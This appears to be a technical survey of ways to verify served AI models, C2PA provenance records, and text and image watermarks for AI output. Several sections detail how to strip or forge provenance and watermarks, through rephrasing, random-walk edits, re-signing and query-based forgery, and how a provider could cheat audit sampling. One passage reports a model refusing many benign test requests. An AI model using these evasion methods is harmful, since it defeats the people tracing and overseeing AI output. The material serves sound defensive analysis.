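Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. A prover could instead run the finished answer through the model once, as auditors do when they re-run answers, and cover all the tokens in one proof. That would still take minutes for an answer that the model generated in seconds.

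Providers can save time by proving several customers' requests together. Lim and Yong packed 12 requests to a model with 1.1 billion parameters into one proof, which took 182 seconds, or about 15 seconds per request. In their simulated service, customers get their answers immediately and the proofs later. Providers can also save time by splitting the work between machines. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and uses a chain of hashes to show that the output of one layer is the input of the next.

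The 70B result is impressive engineering, since it needed a machine with two terabytes of memory, but it is weak evidence about an answer. The provider commits to the values passing between all 163 parts, then proves the first part, the last part and three chosen at random from the 161 in between. If exactly one of those 161 is false, an audit has a 3 in 161 chance of catching it, or 1.9%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault.

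The random choice of which parts to prove must also come from a source the provider doesn't control. If the software derives it from the provider's own commitments, a dishonest provider can make a false commitment, check which parts are chosen, and try again until the choice misses the false ones. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore propose recording the commitment before drawing the random numbers. They don't claim their proofs are zero-knowledge, so a provider that wanted to keep its weights secret would need to add that property.

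Proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the one advertised, because circuits use whole numbers and the provider has to convert the model to use them. Lim and Yong's first conversion of their 1.1-billion-parameter model produced nonsense because it stored some intermediate values too coarsely. After they fixed this, the converted model's top choice for the next token matched the original's about 85% of the time. A proof about the converted model doesn't verify the original's answers, so the provider would have to serve the converted model to its customers.

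A commitment binds a provider to particular weights but doesn't show that they belong to the model it advertises. A provider that commits to a cheaper model from the start can still give a valid proof for every answer. If the advertised model is open, anyone can check the commitment by recomputing it from the published weights. If it is closed, the provider could also prove the committed model's score on a test, as Liang and colleagues do, and customers would then know that their answers came from the model with that score.

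### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in who can use them:

| Method | Extra cost | Who can check | Are the weights secret? | What the customer must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed answer | Almost none | Anyone with the provider's public key | Yes | The provider ran the model it named |
| Statistical test | A few hundred requests | Anyone with access to a trusted copy | Yes, if the trusted copy is an official API | The provider doesn't recognise the test, and the substitute is different enough |
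| Re-running answers | One run of the model per audited answer | Someone with the weights | Only if the auditor keeps them so | The auditor is honest, and the sample is random |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes per answer for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters | Anyone with the commitment | Yes | The committed weights are the advertised model |

Attested hardware is a fifth option. It is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires trusting the chip maker and anyone who can physically open the server.

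Signatures from the big AI companies would solve most of the problem for customers who buy through a relay, because the relay couldn't forge them. Until the companies offer signatures, a customer can use a statistical test to compare the relay's answers with the official API's, repeat the test from time to time, and have its own software block any tool call the customer hasn't allowed. For an open model, re-running a sample at temperature zero gives better evidence and needs no cooperation.

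A government would find it much harder to check another government's AI. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of deployed models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but he judged none of them adequate when the operator is a state able to subvert them.

Customers who buy access to a closed model directly from its maker also have difficulty checking which model they are getting, though the maker has a reputation to protect. They have no independent copy to compare it with, and the maker's signature adds no independent evidence. They can save answers from the first day and test whether the service has changed since. To verify which model was running on the first day, they would need attested hardware or a zero-knowledge proof.

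## Signed provenance records on AI-generated media

Someone who sees a picture in a group chat usually doesn't know who made it and often can't tell whether it came from a camera or a model. Content Credentials put a signed record of a file's origin in the file itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation, maintains the standard. The current version, 2.4, covers most common formats for pictures, video, audio and documents.

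### One picture, two manifests

Suppose a designer asks an image generator for a picture of a lighthouse and gets a JPEG file. Under version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) published in January, the generator attaches a record roughly like this:

1. It writes assertions, which are separate statements about the file. One of them must cover how the file came into being. Here it is a "created" action with the time, the name of the software and a source type, a standard code meaning that a trained model made the whole picture.
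2. It reserves space in the file for the record, hashes everything outside that space and puts the hash in another assertion. The hash has to skip the record because the record will contain the hash.
3. It lists the assertions and their hashes in a claim.
4. It signs the claim. It should also get a time-stamping authority to certify when the signature existed, because without a time-stamp the record stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires.
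5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and writes this into the reserved space.

The designer then opens the picture in a photo editor and uses an AI tool to remove a boat. The editor validates the first manifest, keeps it in the new file and adds a second one. This begins with an "opened" action that refers to the first manifest by its hash, and a further action describes the edit. The picture's bytes have changed, so the editor hashes the file again and signs with its own key. With invented hashes, the result looks like this:

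```
Manifest 1   signer: maker of the image generator
             created; source: trained model
             hash of picture: 6f2a...

Manifest 2   signer: maker of the photo editor
(active)     opened; parent: manifest 1, hash 90c7...
             edited; source: composite with AI-generated material
             hash of picture: b31d...
```

When a program edits a picture that has a signed manifest, it adds a new one, called the active manifest. Only the active manifest's hash has to match the edited picture. Nobody can check the original manifest's hash from the file alone, because the file no longer contains the unedited picture. The link between the two versions therefore depends on the editing program, which checked the original file when opening it and recorded the result. A dishonest program with a trusted key could attach a real photograph's manifest to an unrelated picture. An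 honest program may still omit some edits, and C2PA recommends that tools state whether they have listed every action.

### What a validator checks

Validators may do most of the checks in any order, but they have to look for a valid time-stamp before they judge the certificate. One sensible order is:

| Check | Result if it fails |
|---|---|
| Is there a manifest in the file, or at an address linked to it? | No Content Credentials found |
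| Does the manifest contain a claim? | Rejected (`claim.missing`) |
| Does the time-stamp belong to this signature? | The validator ignores it and uses the current time (`timeStamp.mismatch`) |
| Does the certificate lead back to an issuer on a trust list? | Not Trusted, though the record may still be Valid (`signingCredential.untrusted`) |
| Does the signature match the claim? | Rejected (`claimSignature.mismatch`) |
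| Was the certificate in date at the time of signing? | Rejected (`claimSignature.outsideValidity`) |
| Was the certificate still unrevoked at that time? | Rejected (`signingCredential.ocsp.revoked`) |
| Does each assertion match its hash in the claim? | Rejected (`assertion.hashedURI.mismatch`) |
| Do earlier manifests match the hashes in later ones? | Rejected (`ingredient.manifest.mismatch`) |
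| Does the picture match the hash in the active manifest? | Rejected (`assertion.dataHash.mismatch`, or a similar code for other ways of hashing) |

A record that passes every check is Trusted. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a Valid record is also intact, but its signer may not be on C2PA's list.

As with a signed model folder, a forger who changes the lighthouse's source type from "trained model" to "camera" breaks either a hash or the signature. If the forger signs a new claim with a home-made certificate, the record is Valid but not Trusted. Deleting the manifest is much easier, because the validator then has no record to check and reports no errors.

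A Trusted result proves that someone with a key certified by a listed issuer signed these statements about this file, and that nobody has since changed the statements or the parts of the file that the hash covers. It doesn't prove that the statements are true. C2PA chose this limit deliberately, and one of its principles is that the specification should not judge whether provenance data is good or bad.

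The signer doesn't vouch for everything in the record. The claim lists statements that the signer makes separately from those it merely collected, such as a caption typed by the user. The hash can protect a location in a photo's ordinary metadata from later changes, but the signer isn't responsible for the location's accuracy unless the signer repeats it in its own assertion. A reader who sees a location under a "Trusted" label could easily miss this.

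A missing provenance record doesn't prove whether media is authentic. Photographs taken before the C2PA standard existed have no record, many tools don't write one, and a screenshot or careless export removes it. C2PA advises people to treat content without a record cautiously, which is reasonable, but checking for a record gives the same result for a genuine old photograph and a fake whose record was deleted.

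### Finding a lost record

The hash in the manifest is what C2PA calls a hard binding, and any change to the data it covers causes a mismatch. Even saving the lighthouse image at slightly lower quality does this, whether or not anyone can see the difference. The validator reports the same mismatch for a recompressed copy, a doctored copy and a manifest that belongs to another file. Long videos can use a Merkle tree, so a player can check each block before showing it.

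A soft binding identifies the content instead of the bytes. It can be a watermark, which is a hidden signal in the picture, or a fingerprint, which software computes from the picture without adding anything. To make a simple fingerprint, software might shrink the picture to 8 by 8 grey squares and write 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. A recompressed copy might differ from the original in two or three of the 64 digits, and an unrelated picture in about half. A service that stores manifests with the pictures' fingerprints can then look for the closest match and return its manifest.

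The recovered manifest still describes the original file, so its hard binding fails on the copy. If someone replaces the small flag on the lighthouse with another country's, the 64 digits may not change, and the search will return a genuine manifest for the altered picture. The viewer would have to compare the copy with the original or with the thumbnail in the manifest to see the change. The specification therefore forbids using a soft binding as a hard one.

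C2PA recommends combining embedded records, watermarks and fingerprints because none of them is enough alone. People can strip embedded records and remove or forge watermarks, and fingerprints can produce false matches. The combination should help a lot when a record is lost by accident, if the signer stored a copy in a database that the viewer's software searches. It helps less against a forger, who can damage the watermark and alter the picture enough to avoid a fingerprint match.

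### Saying what the AI did

Source types are coarse labels. They distinguish pictures made entirely by a model, existing material altered with a model, composites with at least one AI-generated element, and human edits. The label for material altered with a model can apply both to removing a speck of dust and to replacing a politician's face.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026) describes two ways to give more detail. The first is an AI-disclosure assertion, which is new in version 2.4. It must give the type of model and can add the model's name and identifier, the scientific field of the content and the degree of human oversight, for example "prompt-guided". The action that used the model refers to this assertion by its hash. Only the type is required, so a disclosure can meet the standard without identifying the model.

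The second way is to mark the altered region. In one of the paper's examples, an AI tool removed a tree from a photograph, and the action records a 415-by-390-pixel rectangle and the position of its corner. A viewer's software could draw this rectangle on the picture. The same method can mark a speaker's face that a model replaced between 32.5 and 47 seconds into a video, a few paragraphs of a PDF, or four seconds of a song.

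Marking regions is optional, partly because some editing tools don't work on clearly defined areas. The editing software supplies the coordinates, and a validator that has only the finished picture can't check that everything outside the marked region is unchanged. Region marks are still useful for honest disclosure, and a newspaper could require its designers to include them.

A manifest can also hold the model's inputs, such as the prompt, reference images, and settings like the random seed. Someone with the same model could use these to try to regenerate the picture, though the rounding differences that complicate re-running text answers would be a problem here too. Prompts can contain personal information, and C2PA says software should get the author's consent before including them.

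### Who may sign

The signer is usually a company, and often not the one a viewer would expect. According to *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the standard, the vendor whose hardware or software made the record signs it. The two signatures on the lighthouse picture therefore identify the companies that made the image generator and the editing software. The extension lets the designer, or the newspaper that commissioned the picture, add separate proof of identity and describe their part in the work.

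C2PA keeps one trust list of certificate issuers and another of time-stamping authorities. Validators must include both, but they can let users add other issuers. They can also offer a private address book of individual signers, which must start empty and change only at the user's request. A newsroom could use the address book to recognise its regular freelancers.

C2PA's conformance programme, launched on 4 June 2025, assesses products that write credentials, products that check them, and certificate issuers. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, over 120 more companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. In February, C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that most applications in use haven't been through the programme.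 Companies can still implement the standard on their own and declare that they meet it, and C2PA advises buyers to ask these companies for a demonstration.

Passing shows that a product follows the specification and meets a minimum level of security, but does not restrict what people photograph or generate with the product.

### Accurate records on misleading pictures

A photograph of a flood in 2024 can have a perfect provenance record and still mislead people who see it in a post about a flood today. The record might contain the date, but viewers would have to open it to find out. Even opening the record wouldn't reveal that a photograph was staged. C2PA treats provenance as one signal among several and leaves viewers to make up their own minds. That fairly describes what a signature can do, but it leaves the hardest part, judging whether the image is misleading, to people who are scrolling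 past.

Photographing a screen is a more direct attack. Someone displays an AI-generated picture on a good monitor, photographs it with a camera that signs its output, and gets a record of a real photograph with the correct time and place. Every statement in the record is accurate, so it passes every cryptographic check. The specification defines an assertion for depth maps, which might reveal a flat screen, but cameras don't have to include one.

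Re-signing is easier because it needs no camera. The designer deletes both manifests from the lighthouse picture, opens it in an approved editor, adjusts the brightness and saves it. The editor accurately records that it opened a file with no manifest and changed it. The validator reports the parent's unknown provenance with an informational code, not a failure code, so the picture can be rated Trusted with no mention of AI.

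C2PA partly addresses this problem. A soft binding might recover the first record, and if an editing program has information that a file came from a model, it can label the source itself. C2PA's implementation guidance discourages replacing an existing record, but recognizes that a publisher may sometimes need to, for instance to remove details of how somebody took a picture. The remaining risk depends a lot on how websites display the result. People will be misled if they take a badge that means "this editing program signed the file" to mean "this is a photograph".

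### Photographers at risk and the power of issuers

A record with the time, place and camera model helps a newspaper check a picture of a protest, but it could also help the police find the photographer. Leaving out the photographer's name may not prevent this. If each camera had its own certificate, for example, anyone could link all the pictures taken with it, and one picture posted under the photographer's name would reveal who took the rest.

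Privacy is a design goal of C2PA's specification, which makes including personal identity optional. A later editor can also redact assertions from an earlier manifest, such as the location, but not the list of actions or the hard binding. The new claim must declare each redaction, and validators check that the data has been removed. The earlier claim still contains the removed assertion's hash, so someone could guess likely locations and test each against it. To prevent this, software can add random data to an assertion before hashing it.

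Redaction protects only the copies made afterwards. The original file still reveals the location if the photographer sends it to an editor or the police seize the phone that holds it. Checking a picture can also leak information, because when a validator queries a certificate's issuer to confirm that the certificate is still valid, an observer may learn which picture somebody is viewing. C2PA therefore makes the online query optional and encourages signers to include the issuer's response in the file.

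The trust list also gives certificate issuers, and C2PA itself, a good deal of power. A small developer whose issuer isn't on the list can follow the specification and still not get a Trusted result. A careless issuer could certify a forger, and a thief with a listed company's key could sign anything until the issuer revokes the certificate. A trusted camera can also sign pictures that aren't authentic captures. Nikon revoked its certificates in 2025 after a flaw let one of its models do this. C2PA lets users add issuers and signers that the list excludes. This works for a newsroom with technical staff, but most people will probably never change the default list.

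### Text

PDF and Office files can hold manifests much as pictures do, but people copy text out of the file, which usually doesn't copy the manifest with it.

Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists the three methods for text in version 2.4 of the C2PA specification. A web page can contain its manifest, or a link to one, in its header. Source code and similar files can use a marked block in a comment. For plain text, the signer turns the manifest into invisible characters and adds them at the end, so that anyone who copies the text also copies the manifest. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library, the specification reserves this last method for cases where no other is feasible.

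The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally choose between different forms of the character before them. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 of them, so each can represent one possible value of a byte. A manifest of 10,000 bytes therefore becomes 10,000 invisible characters, or about 39 kilobytes in the usual encoding, even if the visible message is only two lines long.

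To check the text, a validator removes the invisible characters, puts accented letters into a standard form and hashes the result. The standard form is needed because a computer can store "é" as one character or as "e" plus an accent. The hash still will not match if a word processor has turned straight quotation marks into curly ones. Because the manifest is at the end of the text, a reader who copies only the first paragraph loses it, and one who copies only the last paragraph gets a manifest that no longer matches. Validators should then report, if they can, that the text looks like a fragment of something longer. Pasting two signed passages into one document can also cause an error, because the validator finds two manifests.

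In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. They accept that characters placed this way are unlikely to disrupt searching or display. But the committee had recently discussed a proposal to mark AI text with special control characters, and had largely agreed with a review that such information belongs in a layer above plain text. Unicode has already deprecated or abandoned several similar schemes.

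Embedding the record in invisible characters may be worthwhile for a publisher that wants readers to be able to check a statement. It does little to help catch a student who hands in a chatbot's essay, because retyping the essay or pasting it into a program that strips unusual characters removes the record. A mark would have to be in the choice of words to survive either step.

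## Watermarks detected with a key

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, which allows its text to carry a hidden mark. Watermarking software computes the random numbers used to pick each token from a secret key and the few preceding tokens. Someone with the key can later recompute these numbers without the model and test whether the text follows them more closely than expected by chance.

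Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this kind of watermarking to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but anyone who knows pi can later recognise its digits in the list of moves.

### Counting green words

The best-known early method comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. With a secret key, it works like this:

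1. The software hashes the previous token with the key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token as usual.

The lists change at every step, so no word is always green. The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If *g* of the *T* tokens are green, the score is

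*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, a writer without the key would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the text has 130 green tokens, *z* is about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. They had a small model continue news articles for 200 tokens with δ = 2, and 98.4% of the continuations exceeded the threshold.

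The false-positive rate is calculated as if each token were an independent coin toss. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name gains a point each time, so the detector should count each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that the *z*-score produces more false positives in practice than the formula predicts.

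### A choice that is fair on average

Favouring green words changes what the model writes. In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method that avoids this. As *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It then picks the token with the highest *r*<sup>1/*p*</sup>, where *p* is the token's probability.

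Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. Then "overcast" scores 0.5<sup>1/0.6</sup> = 0.32 and "grey" scores 0.7<sup>1/0.4</sup> = 0.41, so the software writes "grey".

Over many keys, each token wins exactly as often as the model intended. Take a token with probability *p* whose number is *x*. A rival with probability *q* loses if its own number is below *x*<sup>*q*/*p*</sup>, and the chance of that is also *x*<sup>*q*/*p*</sup>. The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − *p*, so they all lose with probability *x*<sup>(1−*p*)/*p*</sup>. Averaging over every possible *x* gives

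∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *x*<sup>(1−*p*)/*p*</sup> d*x* = *p*

and "grey" still wins 40% of the time. With a single key, however, the same preceding tokens always produce the same numbers, so a repeated prompt gets a repeated answer. TextSeal, a version from Meta, restores some variety by switching at random between two keys.

The detector adds up −ln(1 − *r*) over all tokens. Unmarked text averages 1 per token. Marked text scores higher because the chosen tokens tend to have high *r*, but only where the model had a choice. If two tokens are equally likely, the one with the larger *r* is chosen, and the average rises to 1.5. If only one token is possible, it is chosen whatever its *r*, and the average stays at 1, as in unmarked text. A 200-token text with an even two-way choice at every step would score about 300, while unmarked text of the same length would average 200, with a standard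 deviation of 14.

The green-list method has the same limit. With δ = 2, a green word's probability rises from 50% to 88% if the only alternative is an equally likely red word. But if a red word starts at 99%, the green alternatives together rise only from 1% to 7%. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia". Much computer code is similarly constrained, and an essay that the model only proofread contains few words it chose. Most of the watermarked texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector missed were predictable, such as passages the model had memorised.

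### What cryptography can guarantee

A user could notice Aaronson's method by asking the same question twice. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set a stricter standard. Let *D* be any efficient program that may question the model as often as it likes, choosing each prompt in light of earlier answers. The watermark with key *k* is undetectable if

|Pr[*D*<sup>Model</sup> = 1] − Pr[*D*<sup>Marked(*k*)</sup> = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

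Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 over any power of λ. Nobody without the key can tell the marked model from the original, so nobody can observe any loss of quality. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. The construction leaves the opening words truly random and combines them with the key to produce the numbers that steer later choices, so two answers almost never share the same numbers. This works only if the text is unpredictable enough, and undetectability alone does not protect the watermark against editing.

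*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes a watermark that can survive some edits. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols change. In a pseudorandom code, the codewords also look like random noise to anyone without the key. The software uses a codeword in place of the random numbers that would normally help select the model's words. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) explains that the model then acts like a noisy channel. The text carries part of the codeword where the model had several plausible words to choose from, but picks up errors where the choice was forced, much as it would from later edits.

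For any alteration *E* within the code's tolerance, and any text *x* written without the key, the guarantees are roughly

Pr[Decode<sub>*k*</sub>(*E*(Encode<sub>*k*</sub>)) = 1] ≥ 1 − negl(λ)

Pr[Decode<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) = 1] ≤ negl(λ)

so the detector finds a moderately edited mark and almost never flags an innocent text. According to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026), these codes exist if a problem called learning parity with noise is hard enough ("sub-exponentially" hard). The problem is to work out a hidden string of bits from many sums of those bits when some of the sums are wrong. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) adds that the codes are necessary as well as sufficient, because an undetectable, robust watermark on a model that outputs random bits would itself be such a code.

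Choosing practical sizes is harder. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) examines a version whose key is a list of checks, each requiring a few chosen bits to add up to an even number. If each check covers three bits and edits flip 10% of the bits, a check still holds 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random text. But a 1,000-bit codeword has only about 166 million possible three-bit checks, and an attacker can try them all. Using 20 bits per check raises the number of possibilities to more than 10<sup>41</sup>, but after the same edits each check holds only 50.6% of the time, so the detector needs far more text.

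All these detectors need the secret key. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, instead hide a digital signature in the text. The software generates an opening passage *m*, hashes it and signs the hash. It then writes the rest in short blocks, redrawing each block until a public hash function turns it into the next bit of the signature σ. Anyone can read the bits back and check that

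Verify(public key, H(*m*), σ) = 1

If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the private key can produce a valid σ for a new passage. The text keeps its quality only if the model has enough alternatives for each block. Each block must have a min-entropy of at least some α, which means that no single wording has a probability above 2<sup>−α</sup>. At five words per bit, embedding a common 512-bit signature would take 2,560 words.

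Milis and colleagues object that such schemes either work only if an unbroken stretch of text survives or become impractical to construct for predictable text. They conclude that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly checkable at once.

### SynthID and textGrain in use

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the text version of SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks. It picks each token by a tournament. In a three-round tournament, the model draws eight candidate tokens, possibly with repeats. For each round, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. It then compares the candidates in pairs, where a 1 beats a 0 and ties are broken at random. Every token is equally likely to get a 1, so on average the model's probabilities stay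 the same, but the winning tokens have more 1s than unmarked text would. When the same sequence of preceding tokens recurs, the software picks the next token without the watermark.

Google has watermarked text in its consumer Gemini products since 2024. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) cites the published evaluation, which covered nearly twenty million live responses. Users gave watermarked and unwatermarked answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at rates that did not differ significantly. This is strong evidence that the watermark didn't annoy people, but it doesn't show how often a detector finds the watermark.

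Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make generated text identifiable by machine, with a transition period for existing systems. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID's text method. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 marked models, though on six older ones the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes settings such as the temperature. Only approved organisations can use the detector, and Anthropic's explanations give no detection rates.

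In October, OpenAI announced its own watermarking method, textGrain, for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU and as an option for API customers everywhere. OpenAI has published some detection rates for it. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Rates for mathematics were substantially lower. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID, but gives no figures for the comparison.

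These rates allow for 1% false positives, which is a lot if the result could get someone punished. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of 400 tokens, and ChatGPT wrote 500 of them. At OpenAI's rates, the detector would flag 475 of the ChatGPT essays and 95 of the other 9,500, so one in six flagged students would be innocent. OpenAI cites false positives and missed marks as its reason for limiting the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations.

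textGrain gives up some signal by design. It divides the vocabulary into blocks, and the key steers the choice between blocks only within an "entropy budget", so answers to a repeated prompt can still vary. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, work out the cost. In a text of *n* tokens, let a fraction *n*<sup>−*a*</sup> keep their watermark after editing, and let the chance that the model departs from its favourite word be about *n*<sup>−*b*</sup>. As texts get longer, a good enough test can detect Aaronson's method whenever 2*a* + *b* < 1, but textGrain in its basic form only when *a* + *b* < 1/2. In an unedited text (*a* = 0) with *b* = 0.6, for instance, Aaronson's mark is detectable and textGrain's isn't. At 10,000 tokens, that corresponds to a model that departs from its favourite word only 0.4% of the time, as it might in very rigid text.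 The result describes a limit for ever longer texts and doesn't predict the error rate for an essay.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that a company marks its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key by asking the model to copy a string of digits and then choose one of four words. A watermark should make the choice depend on the digits. Ten versions of a published test found nothing in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found this dependence in Fable but not in two models then listed as unmarked. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed a dependence of about the same size. The best evidence came after Anthropic began marking the two comparison models,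 when one of them developed the same pattern without refusing any requests.

SynthID's image watermark has little in common with its text watermark. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which one trained network makes invisible changes to a finished picture and another looks for them. They report that a variant available to partners outperformed other published methods in picture quality and in surviving common alterations. By October 2025, Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames. *Google rolls out public AI detection tool as watermarking race heats up* (2026) reports that the total a year later was more than 180 billion images and videos, plus 240,000 years of audio.

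The public can now use Google's AI detection website to check pictures, video and audio, including some made with other companies' tools. Engadget's *Google's AI detection website is now available* notes that the site doesn't distinguish content AI created from content AI only edited.

### Removing a watermark

*Watermarks Without Verification* collects users' complaints about Claude's watermark, including that it is too easy to remove and that it is impossible to remove. The evidence supports the first complaint much more than the second. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、テキスト用の電子透かし「textGrain」を導入 ChatGPTとCodexはEUから* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for textGrain on 400-token passages. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

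Edits weaken detection so much partly because each token's number depends on the tokens before it. If a method uses the four preceding tokens, the detector can score a token properly only if all five are unchanged. Scattered changes to 10% of tokens leave 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, of tokens properly scorable, and changes to 25% leave 24%.

Rewriting the whole text works better still. Milis and colleagues had a small model rephrase marked answers of about 360 tokens, and also tried replacing 10% of the tokens. They compared attackers with no detector, with one that answers only yes or no, and with one that gives a score for every token. The table shows how often the attack removed the mark:

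| Attack | Watermark | No detector | Yes or no | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Aaronson's method | 70% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Rephrasing | Green list | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Replacing 10% of tokens | Aaronson's method | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72% |
| Replacing 10% of tokens | Green list | 9% | 11% | 16% |

Keeping the detector secret therefore does little to stop someone who is willing to rephrase the text. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, but says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is fair if a person does the rewriting, but text rewritten by another model is still AI-generated.

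Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that no watermark can withstand every such attack if two assumptions hold. The attacker must have a way to compute *Q*(*x*, *y*), the quality of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The attacker also needs a way to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, repeated often enough, can lead to almost any other good answer. The attack then runs as follows:

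1. Start with the marked answer *y*.
2. Make a small random change, such as replacing a few words.
3. Keep the changed version *y*′ if *Q*(*x*, *y*′) ≥ *Q*(*x*, *y*), and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until the text has wandered far from where it started.

A detector with few false positives can flag only a small share of the good answers to a prompt, so a long enough walk through those answers almost certainly ends at one it doesn't flag. The attacker needs neither the key nor a model as strong as the one that wrote the text. The final answer doesn't have to mean the same thing as the original. A cheating student, for example, needs only an essay that would get the same grade.

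In tests on Llama-2-7B, the attack lowered the average *z*-score of the green-list watermark from 6.2 to 1.6 and defeated two other text watermarking schemes. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones.

Both assumptions are harder to satisfy in some cases. An attacker who must keep the exact meaning has fewer good texts to move between, and quality is harder to judge in a specialist report than in a school essay. Zhang and colleagues expect better models to make both easier to satisfy. They also accept that weaker watermarks, which survive only specified kinds of edit, remain useful for keeping AI text out of training data or making cheating less convenient.

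*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, by Christ, Gunn and colleagues, puts the watermark in a model's published weights and proves that an attacker with limited knowledge can't remove it. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which assumes the attacker has more help.

### Forging a watermark

A forger wants the detector to flag text that the model didn't write, for example to blame an AI company for a libel. The easiest way is to start with marked text and change a few words, since a mark that survives light editing will survive light malicious editing. A forger can also ask the model to translate someone else's text. Anthropic confirms that a translation by Claude carries the mark, because Claude chooses every word.

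Adding a watermark to a text without using the model requires some knowledge of how the key affects the model's output. United Nations University cites ETH Zurich research in which attackers gained this knowledge by querying a watermarked model. For under $50 in fees, they learned enough to remove or forge its watermark more than 80% of the time. The schemes they attacked had previously seemed secure, but the result doesn't show how well Claude's or OpenAI's would resist such attacks.

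A detailed public detector would make forgery much easier. When Milis and colleagues edited words in human-written answers without one, the answers passed as watermarked less than 1% of the time. When the detector gave a score for every token, replacing 10% of the tokens forged Aaronson's watermark in 56% of texts. A detector that answered only yes or no gave almost no help.

They propose using two keys and publishing only one. Each key steers about half of the tokens, so in genuine text the scores for the two keys should be similar. A forger who uses the public detector raises only the public score, and the company can test the difference

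*T* = *S*<sub>public</sub> − *S*<sub>private</sub>

where *T* is now a difference in scores, not a number of tokens. A large positive value suggests forgery, and a large negative one suggests removal. The strongest forgeries fooled the detector on almost every text, but the second test caught the majority. Only the company can run that test, so the public would still have to ask it whether a suspicious result was genuine.

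### Why a watermark is weaker evidence than a signature

Suppose a watermarked statement of several hundred words includes "the minister did not approve the payment", and somebody deletes "not". A signature on the statement would no longer verify, but a detector that tolerates changes to 5% of the words would almost certainly still find the watermark. A detector strict enough to catch the deletion would also reject copies in which someone had only corrected a typo. The signature hidden by Fairoze and colleagues' method can prove that the text's opening passage is intact because any change to that passage makes verification fail.

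With the usual secret-key methods, a detection is also hard to prove to anyone else, because whoever holds the key can produce a mark as well as check one, as with a message authentication code. A company therefore can't use its detector to prove to a court that it didn't make the mark itself. A positive result gives only a probability that the company's model chose some of the words. It doesn't identify the user who asked for them, or show whether a person wrote the original and used the model to translate it. C2PA allows for these limits by using watermarks only to find lost records.

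## What happens to marked content after publication

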